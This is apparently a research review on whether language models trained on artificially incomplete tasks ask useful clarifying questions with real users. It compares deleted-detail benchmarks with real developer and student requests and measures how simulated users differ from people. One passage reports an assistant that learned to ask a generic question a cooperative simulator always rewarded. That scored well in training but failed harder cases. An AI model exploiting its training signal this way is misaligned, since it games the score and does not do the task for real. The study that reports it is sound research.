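# Do language models trained on artificially incomplete tasks ask useful questions when real requests are vague?

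## Artificial gaps, real vagueness and what transfer would mean

A clarifying question is one that an AI assistant asks its user, before or during a task, to learn what the user wants. Assistants built on large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text) seldom ask one and instead guess whatever the user left out. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 queries sent to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. The models they tested asked a question in fewer than 11% of those cases, and bigger models did not clearly do better.

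Researchers have therefore begun to train models to ask clarifying questions. This training needs many incomplete tasks, and researchers make most of them by deleting details from complete requests or by giving a simulated user a goal that the assistant cannot see. Real people are vague in other ways and for their own reasons, so a model that asks useful questions on the artificial tasks may or may not do so with real users.

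A request is underspecified when it leaves out or leaves unclear something needed to do what the user wants. Sometimes the goal itself is unclear, as in Zhang and colleagues' example of a user who wants help to "work on" a text, which could mean translating or summarising it. A request can also have a clear goal but lack a detail, as when somebody asks for a laptop recommendation without giving a budget.

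### Three bug reports

Software repair supplies good examples because programmers have written bug reports for decades. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which presents a set of real programming problems for testing models, reproduces a report about SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A function called kernS crashed on the expression 2x/(x−1). The report includes the code that causes the crash and the error message, which shows that the program used a variable before giving it a value. This gives a programmer everything needed to reproduce the error and tell when the bug is fixed.

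A researcher could then delete the error message and the expression that triggers it. Deleting the message alone would do little harm, since anyone could run the expression and see the error. The remaining report might be "kernS fails on some expressions." The person who filed the report knows both missing facts, and the original text still contains them, so a researcher can look up the correct answer to "Which expression fails, and with what error?"

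The third report, an example from *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026), is a message a developer might type to a coding assistant: "this crashes on empty input—fix it." The message doesn't specify what "this" is, what sort of empty input causes the crash, or what the program should do instead. The developer knows what "this" is, and the assistant may be able to work it out from the code. The developer may have a firm view about what the program should do instead, or may never have thought about it. This vagueness is natural rather than synthetic, because nobody produced the message by cutting down a longer one.

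Sometimes the person who wrote the request cannot fill the gap. Another report that OpenAI reproduces describes a setting that a text-processing function accepts but ignores. Its writer was unsure whether they had found a bug or missed something. The people who fixed the code eventually decided that it should print a particular warning, and they settled the wording in a later discussion. The writer could not have told an assistant what that wording should be. A question's answerability is whether the person being asked could plausibly supply what it requests.

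### Two ways to manufacture a gap

Deletion starts with a complete request and removes information from it. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) do this for image descriptions in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. One language model splits the text into single facts, a program picks which to hide, and another model rewrites the remaining facts as an ordinary-sounding request. The assistant sees only this request and can ask about what is missing. A judging model then checks how many of the hidden facts reached the final result. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) instead remove whole categories of information from software issues, such as error messages or reproduction steps. Zhang and colleagues also weaken the words that show what the user wants done, so that a request to summarise an article in five bullet points on its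 economic implications becomes "Help me work on this article".

Trainers can also write a private goal for the simulated user and hide it from the assistant, which means they don't need a complete request to cut details from. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, get their goals by having a model summarise what people wanted in real conversations, for instance to make a text more concise. The simulated user pursues that goal for up to five exchanges, and two judging models, which are also given the goal, mark the conversation out of ten. In *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), one of the goals is an existing article. The simulated user works from a summary of it, and part of the score depends on how closely the finished document resembles the original. These scores are usually a looser measure than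 deletion allows, because a judge's mark for a whole conversation does not show which question earned it.

Both recipes use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user, to answer questions during training. Most simulators are role-played, meaning the trainers instruct a general model to act as a user, perhaps adding that it should not be too detailed. A fine-tuned simulator has had further training on messages that real users wrote. People could answer the questions instead, but M R and colleagues ran roughly 150,000 training conversations, which is too many to hire participants for.

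The training is usually some form of reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. The assistant attempts the same request many times. A program scores each attempt and adjusts the model to make what it did in the better-than-average attempts more likely. The model doesn't need examples of good questions, and it learns to do whatever scores well with this simulator and this judge. Researchers then compare the trained model with the base model, which is the same assistant before the training.

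### What a question is worth

A question is worth asking if the answer could change what the assistant does, and change it for the better. Decision theory has had a measure of this for a long time; *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) traces it to work that Howard published in the 1960s, and Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, used a version to rank clarifying questions about a written post. M R and colleagues state it for assistants as follows:

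V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

Here h is the conversation so far, a is a question the assistant might ask, and o is the user's answer. y is a result the assistant could produce, such as a particular repair to the code, and U(y) is how much that result is worth to this user. E denotes an average weighted by probability, so E[U(y) | h] is the average worth of y given the conversation so far, and E[U(y) | h, a, o] is its average worth given the question and answer as well. E_o averages over the answers the user might give, and max_y means choosing the result with the highest expected worth. The term after the minus sign is the best the assistant can expect if it acts at once, and the term before it is the best it can expect if it asks, gets an answer and then acts. The difference, V, is the value of the question.

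Suppose the message about empty input has only two possible repairs, returning an empty result or stopping with a clear error. The repair the developer wants has a value of 1, and the other has a value of 0. Based on the conversation so far, the assistant gives the empty result a 60% probability of being the one the developer wants. If it acts now, it should choose the empty result, for an expected value of 0.6. If it first asks which repair the developer wants and gets a clear and truthful answer, it will choose correctly, for a value of 1. The question is therefore worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

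If the assistant had been 95% sure, the same question would have been worth only 0.05. This formula leaves out the developer's effort in answering, which must be subtracted. If that effort is valued at 0.1, the question has a net value of 0.3 in the uncertain case and -0.05 in the nearly certain one. An assistant over-asks if it asks in the nearly certain case and under-asks if it stays silent in the uncertain one.

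Whether the developer can answer affects the question's value through o. If the developer in the 60% example has no view half the time and replies "I don't know", which tells the assistant nothing, the expected worth after asking is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The value of the question then drops from 0.4 to 0.2. If both repairs behave the same on every operating system, asking which system the developer uses has a value of zero, even if the developer answers readily.

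Leaving aside the time and effort of asking, a question in theory never has negative value, because an ideal decision-maker can disregard a useless answer, but language models are not ideal. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that success at repairing software often levelled off or declined as the number of questions increased. They attributed this partly to irrelevant material in the answers.

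Nobody can calculate V for a real person, because nobody knows that person's U or the right probabilities, so training uses substitutes. M R and colleagues describe their reward as an approximation to the formula, with the simulator replacing the user and the share of hidden details recovered replacing U. How well the training carries over depends a good deal on how closely these substitutes match the assistant's real users.

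### Why researchers make their own gaps

Artificial gaps are convenient because the missing content is on record. If a researcher hides eight facts and six of them appear in the result, the score is 0.75. A program can calculate this score for every conversation in a training run, and the researcher can choose how much to hide.

A request that was vague from the start, such as "this crashes on empty input, fix it," has no verified complete version. A researcher could write one, but it would be a guess at what the developer meant. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) test models on software issues that a model has shortened, and they decided against scoring issues that were vague to begin with. Without a verified complete version, they could not have told whether a better result came from supplying the missing information or from something else.

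OpenAI ran into the same difficulty when it had 93 software developers screen 1,699 real issues, assigning three to each issue. The screening flagged 38.3% as seriously underspecified. The automatic tests for such an issue may accept only one of several reasonable fixes. In the case of the ignored setting, the tests required the exact wording of a warning that the issue never mentioned. A model could ask a sensible question, get a helpful answer and write a reasonable fix, but still fail the tests. OpenAI has since stopped using even the cleaned-up set, SWE-bench Verified. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* lists task statements with several valid readings among the faults of the original set.

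But having a record narrows what counts as a good question. Ambig-SWE instructs its simulated user to reply "I don't have that information" when a question is unrelated to the full issue or the answer is uncertain. *Asking What Matters* treats a question as answerable if the shortened issue lacks the information and the original contains it, but acknowledges that real users may know more or less than the original issue contains. A model can therefore lose credit for a question that any developer could have answered, because the original report never covered the point.

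### Four things that can change between training and use

Transfer means improvement that persists when the requests, the users or both differ from those in training. At least four things can differ, and a model might handle a change in one but not in another.

The most visible difference is in the wording and content of the requests. Kim and colleagues compared 718 opening requests from developers to coding agents with the problem statements in two standard tests. They found that 88% of the real requests contained a statement of the problem and little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the test problems. In tone, 87% of the real requests were casual, while 94% of the test problems were formal. A model that has learned to notice what is missing from a tidy report has not necessarily learned how to handle a request that leaves out most of the information it needs.

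Real users may also answer differently from simulated ones. Suh and colleagues note that role-played simulators tend to be predictable, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. A model can come to depend on how a particular simulator responds. In preliminary experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a cooperative simulator responded to "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" by revealing the next part of its hidden goal. The assistant soon asked little else, which scored well in training but failed in harder cases that called for precise questions. The researchers had to switch to a stricter simulator.

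A real user may not know the answer to a model's question, whereas a simulator has the deleted fact because somebody wrote it down. In *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, Zimmermann, Premraj and colleagues (2010) surveyed developers and bug reporters on three large software projects and received 466 responses. Developers found steps to reproduce the bug, test cases and stack traces (lists of what the program was doing when it crashed) most helpful, but reporters found these hardest to provide. The reporters were experienced and mostly knew what developers needed. Real gaps therefore tend to occur where information is hard to get, and asking for it doesn't make it easier to get. Wu and colleagues add that people sometimes begin a conversation with only an imprecise idea of their own needs, which a simulator with a written goal represents poorly.

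The last difference is the ambiguity rate, the share of incoming requests for which asking is better than answering. Researchers set this rate when they build a dataset. The test set of Zhang and colleagues contains two vague versions of every complete query, so two thirds of it is vague. They put the figure for real traffic at over half, which is not far off, but a query can lack important information and still be better answered straight away, with the assumptions stated.

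The share of requests that are vague matters because it is hard to make a model ask more questions only where they are needed. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark of data-science tasks, instructions that led models to ask many questions on ambiguous tasks also led them to ask many on complete ones, while instructions that cut the needless questions often suppressed the needed ones too. If an assistant asks a question on 90% of vague requests and 20% of complete ones, one question in ten is needless when two thirds of requests are vague. When only a tenth are vague, two in three of the same assistant's questions are needless.

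A study may test only one of these differences. Pairing new requests with the old simulator tests only the wording and content of the requests. Using real people tests how users answer, but not necessarily whether they know the answer. In the image-description study by M R and colleagues, for example, participants could see the target picture throughout, so they could answer almost any question about it by looking.

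## Comparing manufactured gaps with requests people wrote

The wording and content of requests are the easiest of these differences to study, because researchers can compare two collections of text without running an assistant or recruiting users. This comparison can show whether the gaps a model was trained on resemble the ones people leave, but not whether the model asks good questions.

### Shortened bug reports and vague ones

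Ambig-SWE offers the most direct comparison in software. Vijayvargiya and colleagues took the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which human annotators had judged clear enough to work from, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarize each one. They told it to convey the general problem but leave out enough detail that a coding agent could not solve it. On average, a summary kept 18% of the words in the original issue, and the median summary kept 3% of the issue's specific names and terms.

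In one summary, "a method" fails on a certain kind of input that a similar method handles. The method is Header.fromstring, and someone who had just watched it fail would almost certainly have named it. An assistant given this summary should ask which method is failing, and the simulated user can answer immediately. But a model that learned to ask questions from such summaries would get a lot of practice asking something that real bug reports seldom make necessary.

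Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their GPT-4o summaries with issues that OpenAI's annotators had marked as underspecified, using a language model to describe how the two sets differed. The natural issues more often contained code, error messages or file names, as well as details for reproducing the problem, links, and conversational fragments such as unfinished sentences. No feature was more common in the summaries. GPT-4o had removed more than people tend to leave out, especially code and error messages.

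The natural issues that the researchers reproduce are vague in different ways. In one, about the web framework Django, the writer names the command, the flag and the two functions involved and links to an earlier discussion. In another, the writer asks for "some mechanism" in Sphinx, a documentation tool, that would find related versions of a function and list them together. This writer knows what they would like to see but has apparently not designed the mechanism, so an assistant that asked which one they wanted might not get a useful answer. In a third, the writer asks only for a plain-text way to print one kind of mathematical function in SymPy.

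Vijayvargiya and colleagues cite the SymPy request as evidence that some natural issues are as vague as the study's summaries. But one example doesn't show how common such bare requests are. They add that the missing links and conversational phrasing may not matter, since their agents couldn't open links anyway. That argument doesn't apply to missing code and error messages, which an agent can use. The researchers also did not run agents on the natural issues, so only the comparison of texts connects their results to natural vagueness.

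### Recovering the deleted details

Those results come from three conditions, in which an agent received the complete issue, the summary alone, or the summary plus a simulated user it could question. In the last condition, the prompt told the agent that the user was holding back helpful details and instructed it to ask for them.

All six models fixed more issues when they could ask questions than when they worked from the summary alone, up to 74% more. None did as well as it had with the complete issues. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, came closest, reaching 89% of its own success rate with full information, while Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

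The simulated user had the complete issue, the developers' later discussion of it and a list of the files that needed changing, which people who report bugs seldom know. Claude Sonnet 3.5 obtained file locations from the simulated user in 9% of issues. It repaired 60% of those issues and 38% of the rest. The model chose when to ask, so the two groups of issues may have differed in difficulty. Still, some of the benefit of asking probably came from answers that an ordinary user could not have given. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also noticed that DeepSeek-V2 often asked about details of the code that users would not know. The Claude Sonnet models tended to read the code first and then ask about the program's behaviour.

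In a separate test, the agents could choose whether to ask, and each issue was equally likely to be complete or shortened. When the prompt mildly invited questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing on 44% of the shortened issues and asked needlessly on 8% of the complete ones. When the prompt stressed that success depended on asking, these rates fell to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of three prompts, while Llama 3.1 70B, under the most insistent prompt, asked needlessly on 93% of the complete issues.

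This was also an easy version of the problem, because a model could do well by looking at length alone. Complete issues are usually long and full of code, while their summaries are short and abstract. Length wouldn't help a model recognise that a natural issue is incomplete when it contains code and an error message but omits a decision about the program's behaviour.

### What developers type to coding agents

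People write differently to an assistant that already has their code open than they do in GitHub issues, which they write for strangers who maintain a project. For RealSWE, Kim and colleagues therefore studied requests from SWE-chat, a public collection of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents.

The researchers kept the first request of each session if it asked for new code or help with a bug, which gave them 1,589 requests. More than half were not the developer's own words. Language models had generated 542 of them, mostly plans that the coding tool Claude Code had written and fed back to itself, and other software had inserted or wrapped another 273. The researchers removed these and 56 other unusable requests, leaving 718. Anyone using such logs to study how people write needs to do similar cleaning.

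Kim and colleagues then used a language model to sort the content of each request into categories based on GitHub's templates. The categories for a bug report are the problem, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the bug, details of the computing environment (such as the operating system and software versions) and additional information. The categories for a feature request are the feature, the motivation for it and additional information. Human checkers found 93% of the model's assignments fully appropriate.

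They applied the same scheme to the problems in SWE-bench Verified and in SWE-bench Pro, a harder set. Almost every request in either source stated the problem or the feature. The sources differed in what came with it:

| Information | Developers' requests that include it | Benchmark problems that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Desired behaviour (bugs) | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Steps to reproduce (bugs) | 8.9% | 66.9% |
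| Computing environment (bugs) | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Motivation (features) | 8.9% | 96.1% |

This is why so many more of the developers' requests say little beyond what the problem is, and 64% say nothing else.

These requests can be long. They average 1,427 characters, or roughly 250 words, while the averages for four sets of benchmark problems range from 1,672 to 2,776 characters. A few very long requests may raise the developers' average. But Kim and colleagues count error messages as part of the problem statement, so even a request in the barest category can include a long error message pasted in by the developer.

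The usual gap in a developer's request is therefore nearly the reverse of the one in Ambig-SWE. GPT-4o's summaries describe a problem but omit the technical evidence for it. Developers often have that evidence and can paste it in, but they rarely write what the program should do instead. A model trained on the summaries would learn to ask for error messages, when it should more often ask what the developer wants to happen.

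### What the missing information costs

To measure the effect of such sparse requests, Kim and colleagues built RealSWE, a test that imitates them. They took 381 benchmark tasks whose descriptions covered every category and removed categories until the proportions matched those in SWE-chat. A language model then rewrote what remained as casual instructions, leaving code and error messages unchanged. Although real requests determined which information to remove, no developer wrote the requests that the agents received, so the gaps in RealSWE are also manufactured.

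Seven models attempted each task from the original description and from the rewritten request, without being able to ask questions in either case. Every model succeeded less often with the rewritten request, by 4.0 to 8.0 percentage points (6.4 on average). The drop was larger for bug fixes (9.1 points) than for feature requests (3.7 points). The models' ranking also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro moving from fourth place to second. The seven did not include the strongest models of the time, which might have handled the rewritten requests better.

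Varying one thing at a time also made it possible to identify what caused the loss. Changing the style while keeping all the information had no consistent effect. This supports Vijayvargiya and colleagues' view that conversational phrasing matters little to agents, at least when a model has done the rephrasing. For bugs, removing the additional information, the environment details and the steps to reproduce lowered success by 1.8 points in total, too little to distinguish from chance. Removing the desired behaviour as well lowered success by another 8.0 points, and the loss was clear in all four models tested. For feature requests, removing the motivation lowered success by 3.4 points on average, but the loss was clear in only one model when each was considered separately.

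The finding about steps to reproduce is surprising, because the developers in Zimmermann and colleagues' survey valued them highly. Perhaps this is because a coding agent can easily run the program and try different inputs. The agents also had access to any error messages throughout. If the finding holds more widely, it is encouraging for clarifying questions, because reporters in that survey found steps to reproduce hard to provide. Someone who has encountered a bug can usually say what they expected to happen. However, Kim and colleagues warn that some developers leave out the desired behaviour because they have not decided on it themselves.

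Knowing the desired behaviour may also help less in practice than in the evaluation. For tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the researchers merged the problem description with a separate list of requirements, which specifies the behaviour that the automatic tests check. Some of this text presumably ended up in the desired-behaviour category. A developer's one-sentence answer is unlikely to match the tests so exactly.

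Other studies report much larger losses. The researchers who trained CLARITI, a model that asks clarifying questions about software issues, found that deletion cut success by about 20 points, from 43.8% to 23.7%. Heavier deletion may explain much of the difference from RealSWE's 6.4-point loss, but the two studies used different agents and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In *AM-Bench* (2026), another test of agents on incomplete tasks, the effect of missing information depended on what was missing and what the researchers measured. When the goal was ambiguous or absent, the completion rate was 57.2 points lower than with full instructions. When a constraint was ambiguous or absent, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73.0 points. Some of the runs that failed for lack of a goal had stopped to request information, so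 a completion score counts even a sensible question as a failure if nobody is there to answer it.

The size of the loss matters for training because it limits how much a question can be worth. Suppose that a correct repair has a value of 1, as in the earlier example, and that the developer always knows the desired behaviour. Asking for that behaviour would be worth about 0.08 on average on RealSWE's bug reports, before subtracting the effort of answering. Recovering everything deleted in the CLARITI study would be worth about 0.20. If the effort of answering is valued at 0.1, asking every time would be worthwhile on the CLARITI tasks but not on RealSWE's. A question is worth far more than average on some requests, and a good assistant would pick those out. But training a model only on tasks where asking is nearly always worthwhile does little to teach it to be selective.

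### Questions from students and researchers

A similar mismatch appears outside software. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, studied a chatbot that answers administrative questions at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. They had Google's Gemini Notebook write 1,851 questions based on the faculty's web pages and documents. They also asked students what they had recently needed to know, and collected 322 questions from 89 of them.

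The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, compared with 6.8 for the students' questions. The software produced a full sentence about the administrative conditions for registering for the next semester, for example, while a student might write just "Timetable?" Students also asked more often about class schedules, which made up 27.0% of their questions and 8.3% of the generated ones. Another 7.5% of the students' questions were about the academic calendar, which none of the generated questions covered.

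This study is relevant to an earlier step in making training tasks, which is choosing the questions to delete details from. The generated questions had the wrong mix of subjects, and deleting details from them would not fix that, however realistic the deletions were. Because the generated questions were complete, the study does not compare deletion with natural vagueness.

Kucia and Gawlik could not match 49% of the students' questions to any page in the chatbot's collection. Some depended on the student's own circumstances, some needed current data and some were too ambiguous. A clarifying question would help when the request is ambiguous or depends on the student's circumstances, since a student can say which course they are taking. It would not help when the request needs current data, such as whether tomorrow's class has moved, because the student doesn't have that information. The 49%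 figure combines all three groups, so it can't be used to estimate how often the chatbot should ask a clarifying question.

The test measured the chatbot's search component, not its ability to ask questions. Depending on the configuration, the search put the right page among its top five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions and 53% to 55% of the students' questions that had a matching page. The configuration that did best on the generated questions had no advantage on the students' questions and took longer.

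Natural questions can also mislead an evaluator. The students asked about the same few pages so often that a system that always returned the five most popular pages would have scored 54.5%, as high as the best configuration. As Kucia and Gawlik acknowledge, the survey may also have encouraged very short questions, because people put less effort into a survey than into getting help they need.

Another way to study natural gaps is to look at what people add when they revise their queries. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) compared the first and final versions of queries that junior researchers wrote for deep research agents, which are AI systems that search for sources and write up what they find. The additions fell into three groups: scope (such as a period, place or population), terminology and preferences. Only 21% of the first queries lacked more than one of these. The paper then used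 the three groups to decide what to remove from complete queries for its own test.

This gives a record of the missing information from the person who left it out. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had no such record for their natural issues. But people may change their minds between the first query and the last, so an addition may be a new wish rather than something they had in mind from the start and didn't mention.

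### People with the whole question in front of them

Researchers can also give people a complete question and see how much of it they pass on to an assistant. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) cites one such experiment and reports that annotators who had to reproduce complete instructions through a chat interface revealed the entire instruction only 34% of the time.

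The original experiment, *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), measured something different. It gave 650 online workers multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a standard test. The workers had to consult a chatbot before choosing an answer, and they earned a small bonus for each correct one. Nobody asked them to reproduce the question. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, reasoning that people usually have their own questions in their heads rather than in a document.

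The 34% is the share of conversations in which the person's first real message was a near-exact rephrasing of the question, the chatbot gave an answer, and the person submitted that answer. It excludes people who typed out the whole question but rejected the chatbot's answer. The share of people who passed on the full question, which Chang and colleagues do not report separately, is therefore at least 34% and could be much higher. The figure does not support the claim that people leave something out two thirds of the time.

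Chang and colleagues also looked at questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly when given the full text, and found over 300 conversations in which a person using GPT-4o still submitted a wrong answer. In 69% of these conversations, the first message was not a near-exact copy of the question. Often the person had asked a related but different question, for instance by leaving out a number needed for a calculation. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of the 300-plus conversations, so most of the failures did not come from people ignoring a correct answer. Because these conversations were selected for failure, they do not show how common such omissions are overall.

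Unlike the software studies, this design keeps the complete question on record and has a person, rather than a program, decide what to leave out. Its drawback is that the workers did not choose the questions and could reread them at any time. They could have answered almost any clarifying question by looking at the screen, which people with half-formed wishes of their own cannot do.

Chang and colleagues' participants sometimes changed the question itself, which creates a kind of gap that deletion doesn't produce. An assistant then has to notice that something is wrong as well as that something is missing. Laban and Hayashi, by contrast, make incomplete requests by splitting a full instruction into pieces, which a simulated user reveals one at a time, always starting with the overall aim. In their example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and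 only later mentions how fast he makes snowballs and how fast they melt. Average scores across 15 models fell from 90% with the full instruction to 65% with the pieces, even though everything the simulated user reveals is true to the original and the conversation always supplies enough information if it runs to the end.

### What the assistant can find out for itself

An assistant needs to ask about missing information only if it cannot find it more easily in some other way. Coding agents often can, by searching the project for the right file or running the program to recover a deleted error message. In RealSWE, most models took slightly more steps on the sparse requests than on the originals, and Kim and colleagues think the models were exploring the code to make up for what was missing. Exploring the code is less help in working out what behaviour the developer wants, which may exist only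 in the developer's mind. The chatbot in Chang and colleagues' experiment had no project to search, so only the participant could supply a number they had left out.

Deleting information from tasks therefore creates some gaps that a capable agent should fill without asking, and it can miss gaps that only the user can fill.

| | Manufactured gaps | Requests people wrote |
|---|---|---|
| What is missing | Mainly code, error messages and specific names in Vijayvargiya and colleagues' summaries | Usually the desired behaviour or the motivation in Kim and colleagues' coding requests; scope, terminology or preferences in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* |
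| How much is missing | Most of the detail: the average summary repeats 18% of the issue's words | Varies widely: 64% of coding requests contain only a problem statement, but that can include a long error message |
| How it is worded | Abstract prose in the summaries; accurate fragments of the original in Laban and Hayashi's test | Casual and often phrased as a command in coding; 6.8 words on average among Kucia and Gawlik's students; sometimes a different question from the intended one, as Chang and colleagues found |
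| Whether the surroundings supply it | Often, in software: an agent can find files and reproduce many errors | Partly: code may hint at what a developer wants, but 49% of the students' questions had no matching page |

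## Comparing simulated users with people on the same tasks

To study how people respond to an assistant's questions, researchers can give a person and a simulator the same task, connect both to the same assistant and compare the conversations. A collection of requests isn't enough for this because it only shows how people open a conversation.

### 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated users with people on τ-bench, which tests an assistant on customer-service requests for an airline and an online shop. Each of its 165 tasks has instructions describing what the customer wants, a database of bookings or orders, and company rules for the assistant to follow. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues instead recruited 451 adults in the United States, in three separate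 groups that each covered all the tasks. They then ran the same tasks using 31 simulators, with the same assistant, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Most of the simulators were language models told to play the customer, while four had extra training to imitate users or behave more like humans.

The researchers measured four aspects of the customers' behaviour by counting words and patterns in their messages. Communication style covers message length, politeness and how often a message has three words or fewer. Information pattern covers the share of the customer's text that comes in the first two messages, and how many order numbers, email addresses and other identifiers each message contains. Clarification covers the customer's expressions of doubt or certainty and the customer's own questions, including challenges such as "are you sure?", but not the assistant's clarifying questions. Error reaction covers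 frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

For each count, Zhou and colleagues calculated how closely a simulator matched people:

overlap = 100 × 2·min(M, H) / (M + H)

The overlap between the simulator's figure, M, and the figure for people, H, is 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H), so identical figures would give 100. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's messages. The overlap is therefore 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or 47.6. The score for each aspect of behaviour is the average of its overlaps.

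The overlap score does not show whether a simulator does something more or less often than people do. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%, for an overlap of 66.7. A simulator that expressed uncertainty half as often as people would get the same score, although it would probably be easier to deal with.

A fifth measure, calibration error, compares the assistant's success rate with the simulator to its success rate with people. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, found the gap between the two rates at each level, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. If half the tasks were in levels with a gap of 10 percentage points and the other half were in levels with a gap of 20, the calibration error would be 0.15. The last measure is how closely a simulator's ratings of the assistant agreed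 with people's. The User-Sim Index is the average of all six measures on a scale from 0 to 100, after converting the calibration error so that higher is better.

| Who played the customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (one group compared with another) | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
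| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B (trained to act as a user) | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models, but still fell far below the level at which groups of people resembled each other. More capable models did not reliably score higher. For example, GPT-4o mini scored 72.1, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

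The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a simulated user show why the index needs to be read alongside its parts. The assistant's success rates with this simulator were as close to its rates with people as the rates for different groups of people were to each other, but the simulator's behaviour was among the least human. A simulator can therefore predict well how often an assistant will succeed with people, even if its conversations are quite different from theirs. That may be acceptable for ranking assistants, but it matters more for training, which adjusts a model according to what it did in those conversations.

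### How the simulators behaved

One task was to return an air purifier. When the assistant asked for a name and postcode, the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the user, answered the same question in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and later thanked the assistant. The conversation took eight turns with the person and three with GPT-4o.

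The difference in style was typical, with only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages having three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulators also tended to give information earlier. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5 mini used 43% of its words in the first two messages, compared with 32% for people. When things went wrong, people sometimes complained that the situation was ridiculous, whereas simulators tended to politely suggest trying something else. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people. However, Zhou and colleagues counted these reactions across the whole conversation, without checking whether the assistant had just made a mistake.

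The simulators also rated the assistant more generously than people did. Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-5.1's ratings in detail and found that it rated the assistant's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance higher by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the assistant had completed the task. The survey also covered whether the assistant had asked too many questions and how much effort it took to answer them. Accurate ratings of these would be useful in training because they would help measure how much each question burdens the user.

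τ-bench's automatic score doesn't supply that price either. It checks the final state of the database, and people considered 70.6% of the conversations it failed to be successful.

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found even larger differences in more open-ended tasks. In the study, 146 people and a set of simulated users planned trips, meals, gifts and ways to learn new skills with an assistant. People wrote an average of 37 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn, and the simulators wrote 178. People more often worked through a plan step by step, while simulators more often asked for the whole plan at once. The simulators gave positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations and promised to follow the advice in 95.6%. People gave exclusively positive feedback in 25.1% and promised to follow the advice in 13.6%. Most people gave no feedback.

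Wang and colleagues' comparison is less controlled than Zhou and colleagues'. The people used assistants from several companies, while the simulators used only GPT assistants, and the people's tasks were more varied. But the choice of assistant cannot explain much of the gap in feedback, because people gave no feedback in 76.5% of their conversations with GPT assistants and 68.6% of those with other assistants.

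Simulated users can write messages nearly as short as people's. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played the customer in τ-bench's retail tasks and wrote 13.4 words per message, only about one more than American participants did, but it used polite expressions about twice as often. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared language models with people who play patients for medical training, using conversations about respiratory complaints. The models reproduced the clinical content fairly well but used fewer hesitations and filler words. The comparison did not test whether someone questioning the two kinds of patient would get the same results.

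Instructions alone may not make a simulator realistic. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human figure of 11% on those tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human figure of 6%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of search assistants, simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message and real users wrote 12.8. Changing the instructions altered averages like these, but a classifier could still easily tell simulated sessions from real ones.

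### When simulators push back more than people

Simulators do not always push back less than real users. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed a claim by the user, taken from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. The study had simulators write the user's next message and compared it with what the real user had written.

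Among the real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. The main simulator, a GPT model, pushed back 27.1% of the time in each case. Four of the five simulators that Huang tested pushed back more often overall than people did.

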